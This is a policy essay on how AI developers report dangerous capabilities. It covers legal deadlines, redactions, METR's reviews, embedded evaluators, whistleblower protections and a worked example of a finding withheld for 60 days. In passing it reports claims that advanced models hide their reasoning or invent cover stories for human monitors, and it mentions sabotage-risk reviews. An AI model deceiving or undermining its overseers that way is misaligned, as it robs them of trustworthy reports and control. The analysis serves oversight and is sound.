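*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive each kind of information. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details, such as the methods and computing power used to build a new model. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and of ways to reduce the risk. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own.

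Sharing reports only with members gives developers a reason to join, but it could keep an urgent warning from a developer that needs it. Suppose five developers know that a certain prompt gets models to help with nerve agents, and a sixth has refused to join. The sixth developer's model may be just as vulnerable, and its customers had no say in the decision. The coordinator should be able to warn a non-member about a specific danger while still denying it the members' other reports.

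### Reporting before release

The June order sets the head start by counting back from the day a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, there is no such day. The developer could still ask whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model, but the order sets no deadline for asking.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may increasingly keep their most advanced systems in-house, because they can use them to speed up their own AI research. It recommends giving selected government agencies a system card by the time staff start using such a model. The agencies would also learn which employees can use it, for what purposes and under what safeguards. In the most serious cases, an agency could veto some of the company's decisions. The public would get only a general outline of the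 safety arrangements, partly because more detail might encourage rivals to race.

Stix and colleagues suggest that, in return, a government could offer physical protection for data centres or access to energy. This would make reporting more attractive, but a company that depends on officials for electricity has a reason to report only what will please them. Officials who have promised a company power and land may also be reluctant to hear that its model is dangerous.

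In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix had earlier proposed exchanging information in stages. They divide the path towards a dangerous capability into zones. Whenever internal tests showed that a model had reached a new step on this path, the developer would tell a government AI safety institute immediately, before release. The institute would guard the information more strictly as the model got closer to the dangerous capability, and could classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries would also warn one another.

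In hacking, an early step might be explaining a known flaw, and a later step might be finding new flaws without help. Officials who received reports at each step could start preparing before the model could carry out a whole attack. The plan's weakness is that ability can jump from one model to the next, as it did in Anthropic's Firefox test. Even so, a report on the earlier model's few successes would have given officials a reason to ask about its successor.

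Companies' own promises tend to be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The developer wrote that it engaged with governments and would sometimes work with officials on risk assessments, but it didn't specify what it would tell them or when.

### Deadlines in law

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines. The EU's deadlines are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

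| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
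| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice | A full report on a model's risks and safeguards | When the model goes on the market |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | None |

The shortest reporting deadlines apply to incidents, and the discovery of a dangerous capability usually doesn't count as one. Under SB 53, incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Incidents also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's discovery that Mythos Preview could write exploits would probably not have met any part of this definition, though it might have appeared in a quarterly summary up to three months later.

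The EU code covers such findings better, because a developer's report on a model must include the results of risk assessments, but that report is due only when the model goes on sale. The code also requires developers to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of weights within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. O'Brien and colleagues note that US deadlines for reporting cyberattacks also vary. A 2022 law requires infrastructure operators to report within 72 hours, while guidelines give federal agencies one hour.

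The laws also let developers and officials keep much of this from the public. California exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly overview without company names. When a developer publishes a safety document, it can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. New York's final law follows California's closely.

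The evidence is preserved for those five years, but there is no date by which the developer must reveal it. A developer could redact a hacking method in January and keep it redacted after open models had caught up in the summer. It would fit the measured lags much better if security redactions lapsed after six months unless the developer renewed them with reasons.

In Europe, developers send the full report to the AI Office in Brussels, except for anything that a country's national security law forbids them to share. An American developer might therefore have to leave out the NSA's classified test results, although European hospitals and power companies would face the same attacks as American ones. The public gets a summary of the report where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

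### A deadline to speak and permission to stay silent

When the 30 days in the June order end, the developer may release its model, and the developer and the government may both stay silent about what they found. A reporting deadline, by contrast, would require the developer to tell someone by a set date.

People outside the arrangement need the first kind of clock. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Developers report to California under its rules and to Brussels under Europe's, but none of the rules in the table requires them to warn Australia.

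Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a foreign health insurer's database. If the developer had to warn the insurer's government within 72 hours, the insurer could start fixing the vulnerability and checking its records by 4 March. If the developer could wait until it finished its own investigation in June, patients might go three months without knowing that someone had their data. The developer might have a good reason to keep the method of attack secret during that time, but the insurer can act on a warning that leaves the method out.

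Under the EU code, a developer's first report can be brief. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A similar rule for warning foreign victims would have to name a contact in each country, because a developer can't be expected to work out overnight which ministry is responsible for a breached database.

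### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers also have to consider what a government may do after they report. In June 2026, the same month as the order, US government action led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. Homeland Security Newswire describes the action as export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, and as an example of the administration judging a model unsafe for release. The suspension was temporary, and by August Anthropic was giving more defenders access to Mythos 5.

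The June order ruled out compulsory licensing only under its own framework. The government kept its other powers, and a developer that volunteers a finding can't be sure which of them officials will use. Anthropic had a further reason to worry because, Tom's Hardware reports, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview came out, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

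The risk of suspension could discourage reporting. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $200 million, and an early report would raise the chance of one from 1% to 3%. The report would then cost the developer $4 million on average. It might prevent $50 million of damage to hospitals and banks, but the developer would receive none of that benefit. If government testers offered help worth only $1 million, the developer would do better financially by not reporting.

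The figures are invented, and some developers would report anyway. Silence also has risks, since officials may treat a company more harshly if they learn of a danger from a whistleblower or a newspaper. If the developer is about to announce the capability, telling the government a month earlier may hardly change the chance of a suspension. The deterrent is probably strongest for findings that would otherwise stay inside the company, and governments are least likely to discover those findings themselves.

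A legal duty to report would remove the developer's choice of whether to report, but a developer could respond by testing less thoroughly. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that tests less will discover fewer incidents. A duty to report therefore works better when combined with a duty to test.

O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to ensure that companies do not risk legal penalties by sharing results. This protection needs a limit, because a government that promised never to act on a report could not block a model that was too dangerous to release. The government could promise not to fine a company on the basis of a voluntary report, but keep the power to restrict the model for a fixed period, with written reasons. It would also help if the office that received reports could not punish companies. O'Brien and colleagues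 note that companies may be less worried about reporting to an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because it is not a regulator. CAISI is such an institute, but under the June order the NSA director decides which models are covered.

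## Who checks a secret that outsiders cannot see

A developer that keeps quiet about a new way to attack software may be protecting hospitals that have not yet repaired their systems, or a product launch. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the evidence that would reveal the motive is also secret.

A published report can leave outsiders with the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative, and nobody without the private version could have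 known that.

### What employees told Axios

Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) on 24 November 2026. Much of the report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely | Unnamed sources |
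| Those models are far more powerful than anything on sale | Unnamed sources, with some public results that point the same way |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for human monitors | Unnamed sources |
| Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones | Unnamed sources |
| Unreleased models took part in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face | Public record |
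| New safety requirements at OpenAI could slow its releases | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| Anthropic delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security | An Anthropic spokesperson |

The public results include proofs of hundreds of mathematical problems, which an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce. These results suggest that the internal models are strong, but not that the companies cannot control them. Outsiders' only evidence about control comes from the unnamed sources and the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson did not deny a problem, and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

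Two dozen people is a large number for a story of this kind, but "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The employees who most want disclosure are also the most likely to talk to a reporter, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Insiders can also misjudge their own models. In informal votes in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought.

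Even so, the report shows how much less outsiders know than insiders. Hundreds of people inside a company may know roughly how capable its next model is and whether its safeguards work, while regulators and customers learn of it from a news website.

### Whether secrecy concentrates power

Some critics of this gap worry less about attackers than about the companies themselves. Their argument has four premises:

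1. A developer has a model much more capable than anything others can use.
2. The model gives its owner a growing advantage.
3. Outsiders cannot see the advantage in time to respond.
4. The owner can then do things that others would have prevented.

Both companies have shown results from such models, which is fairly good evidence that the models exist. There is also some evidence that the advantage grows. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. At twice the old pace, a 60-day secret would conceal progress that used to take about 120 days.

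Outsiders struggle to see this advantage because they depend on the companies' own accounts. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan said that developers often run internal models with important safeguards switched off, so tests published before a release may not reflect how staff have used the model. Both companies have acknowledged switching off safeguards in tests that led to real break-ins. For similar reasons, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

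The last premise is the weakest. A better model can win a company customers and researchers without giving it power over anyone's government. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other, and open models catch up within months on at least some skills, so one company's lead may not last. The argument is more convincing when applied to regulators. If officials depend on a developer to tell them what its model can do, the developer largely decides when they can act.

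Anthropic argues that disclosure can make matters worse. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument against disclosure is even stronger for a hacking method.

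McCandlish gave a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same redactions. Both may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell whether the safety reason would have been enough by itself. The worry about power is a reason to tell somebody independent that the capability exists, how strong it is and how the company is using it. A developer could do that without publishing the method, which McCandlish argued against, or anything else an attacker could use. Telling only the government would shift some of the power to it rather than spread it more widely, and the US government has not published its own testing framework.

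### An independent committee

In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed that researchers could withhold dangerous material only if a committee approved, so that the developer would not decide alone. The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge was proprietary, but important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. Claims that support a decision to release a model would need review by a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments on people. A decision to hold back a model because of a dangerous capability would presumably need the same review.

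The members would complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access could reduce the danger
4. how far the material will be released, on a four-level scale from public to delayed
5. a date or condition for considering wider release.

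If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse. A public log then records what kind of material the researchers are withholding, the level of release, the date for reconsidering it and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, its continuation past that date or the choice of members. A new committee hears each challenge, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

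The log is probably the most useful part, because an outsider can notice a missed date without knowing the secret. Outsiders would find it harder to challenge the restriction itself, since the log need not include the full account of who might misuse the material. The template also allows a condition instead of a date, so a committee could write "when the risk has fallen" and leave outsiders nothing to check. Navaie sets no time limit for the second committee, so a 60-day extension could run out before anyone ruled on it.

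The committee can judge only what someone brings to it. The scheme is meant for research claims, and a company that finds a dangerous capability during training may never write it up as research. Navaie concedes that the proposal is untested, that a rich organisation could produce convincing but hollow paperwork, and that a company adopting it alone would take on burdens its rivals avoid. He suggests that journals, funders and regulators could require it. Journals have little influence over a company that does not want to publish, so regulators seem the only realistic option of the three for capability findings.

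### A reviewer who sees the unredacted report

METR has tried a different check, reading a company's full risk report and telling the public whether the redactions are fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a report on whether two Claude models might undermine their developer or users. METR compared the full and public versions and asked what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were true, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with Anthropic. It found the redactions justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public summary of some of the removed evidence.

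METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same test to five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and thought the fifth label should also have mentioned Anthropic's own security. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

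An outside reviewer can also find mistakes unrelated to redaction. In a later review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

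These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It did not use the veto, and METR changed the wording of only one minor point. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. A company can also decline to have a report reviewed. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), as of August 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the latest risk report but had not done so.

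The public can see less when the subject is more sensitive. METR could say of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. It could not say this in November about its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

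Readers of that report therefore know that the evidence is missing and that an outsider has seen it, but they have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reviewer that needs the company's permission to return next year has some reason to soften its criticism. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because a company would find it harder to dismiss two independent objections.

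### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them about as much access as employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no common set of rules, are in a weak position relative to the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

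An embedded evaluator could catch things that a reviewer of finished reports would miss, such as a finding that never reached a report. But Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of tie. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, but it was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. It acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

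On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors get less access than an employee, because they receive only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

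Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells the team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

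These are better terms than a general veto. However, Apollo's task is to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Nobody has asked it to decide whether OpenAI has kept a dangerous capability secret for too long. An evaluator that found a secret kept past its deadline would need a contract that allowed it to object.

### Legislators

A congressional committee can demand documents and question witnesses under oath without a company's invitation, but it has to know that a finding exists before it can ask about it. Representative Gottheimer could press Anthropic in a letter about its partners' confidentiality terms because people outside the company knew that those terms existed.

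Congress was able to oversee the Manhattan Project because the project needed its funding. An AI company funded by investors doesn't need money from Congress, but a law could require developers to notify a small committee of each serious finding that they withhold for more than, say, 30 days. The notice would state the type of danger, the date the secrecy ends and who could extend it, but would not describe the method. Committee members would still need technical staff to judge whether an extension made sense, which would increase the number of people with access to the secret.

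### Protected whistleblowing

The other checks all depend partly on what the company hands over, but an employee who knows about an unjustified secret can report it even if the company has kept it out of every record.

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

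Confidentiality agreements restrict reporting less than many employees probably assume. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a developer that extends a voluntary embargo usually breaks no law, so the employee would have to argue that the extension created a specific and substantial danger. That is hard to show when the harm is that other companies don't know to check their software.

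An employee who wants to report a concern is in a worse position if the government has classified the finding. Staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress, but an AI company's employee may not qualify for this route. The law does not protect agency staff and contractors who give the same material to a newspaper. California law can protect an employee who reports to the state's attorney general, but it can't authorise them to hand over classified test results.

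Employees also have reason to doubt that the law would protect them for talking to an outside evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, such fear weakens embedded evaluation too, because much of what an evaluator learns comes from conversation.

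Compartments make whistleblowing even harder, because if only eight people know about a finding, an anonymous complaint has only eight possible authors. A reviewer can partly make up for this by asking the company whether anyone has blown the whistle. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had done so about the risk report or the documents behind it.

### A finding withheld for 60 days

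Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its unreleased model can break into a remote login program used by 1,000 hospitals. The developer tells the program's maker and decides to withhold the finding until 30 April or until 95% of the hospitals have installed a patch, whichever comes first. The maker releases a patch on 5 April. By 20 April, 960 hospitals have installed it.

The secret should now end. But on 28 April the executive in charge asks for another 60 days, until 29 June, to protect the remaining 40 hospitals. She doesn't mention that the company plans to launch the model on 15 June. The makers of similar programs still don't know to look for the same flaw. The developer could protect the 40 hospitals by contacting them directly, so the extension is hard to justify.

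| Check | Record it would need | How the extension could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The signed template with the 95% condition, and the maker's installation figures | The template says only "when the risk has fallen" |
| Outside reviewer | The full finding, the request for an extension and permission to publish a verdict | The company vetoes the review or never asks for one |
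| Embedded evaluator | A register of all withheld findings with their end dates, and the launch calendar | The contract covers only other questions |
| Legislators | A notice with the end date and the name of the person who can extend it | No law requires the notice |
| Whistleblower | The original end condition, the installation figures and someone who may lawfully receive them | The extension breaks no law, or the employee fears dismissal |

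Timing matters as much as access. METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in two weeks and finished it in three. At that speed, a reviewer who had to publish by the end of April would need the file by 9 April, well before anyone asked for the extension. When the secrecy period is this short, the company should choose the reviewer on the first day. It could also publish a hash commitment to the signed template, so that nobody could change 95% to 99% in April without being detected.

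The secrecy should also end on 30 April by default, so that the executive cannot prolong it by delaying the meeting. To get an extension, she would have to produce the installation figures, and her request would fail because of them.

Most of the checks rely on the company having recorded the finding, so they can fail together. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that the committee, the reviewer, the embedded evaluator and a whistleblower each have an independent 50% chance of stopping an unjustified extension. Together they would stop about 94% of such extensions. If 30% of findings never entered any register, only a whistleblower could act on those, and the share stopped would fall to about 81%. Without the whistleblower it would be about 61%. A company could therefore satisfy the committee, the reviewer and the evaluator and still keep a convenient secret if its employees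 were afraid to talk.
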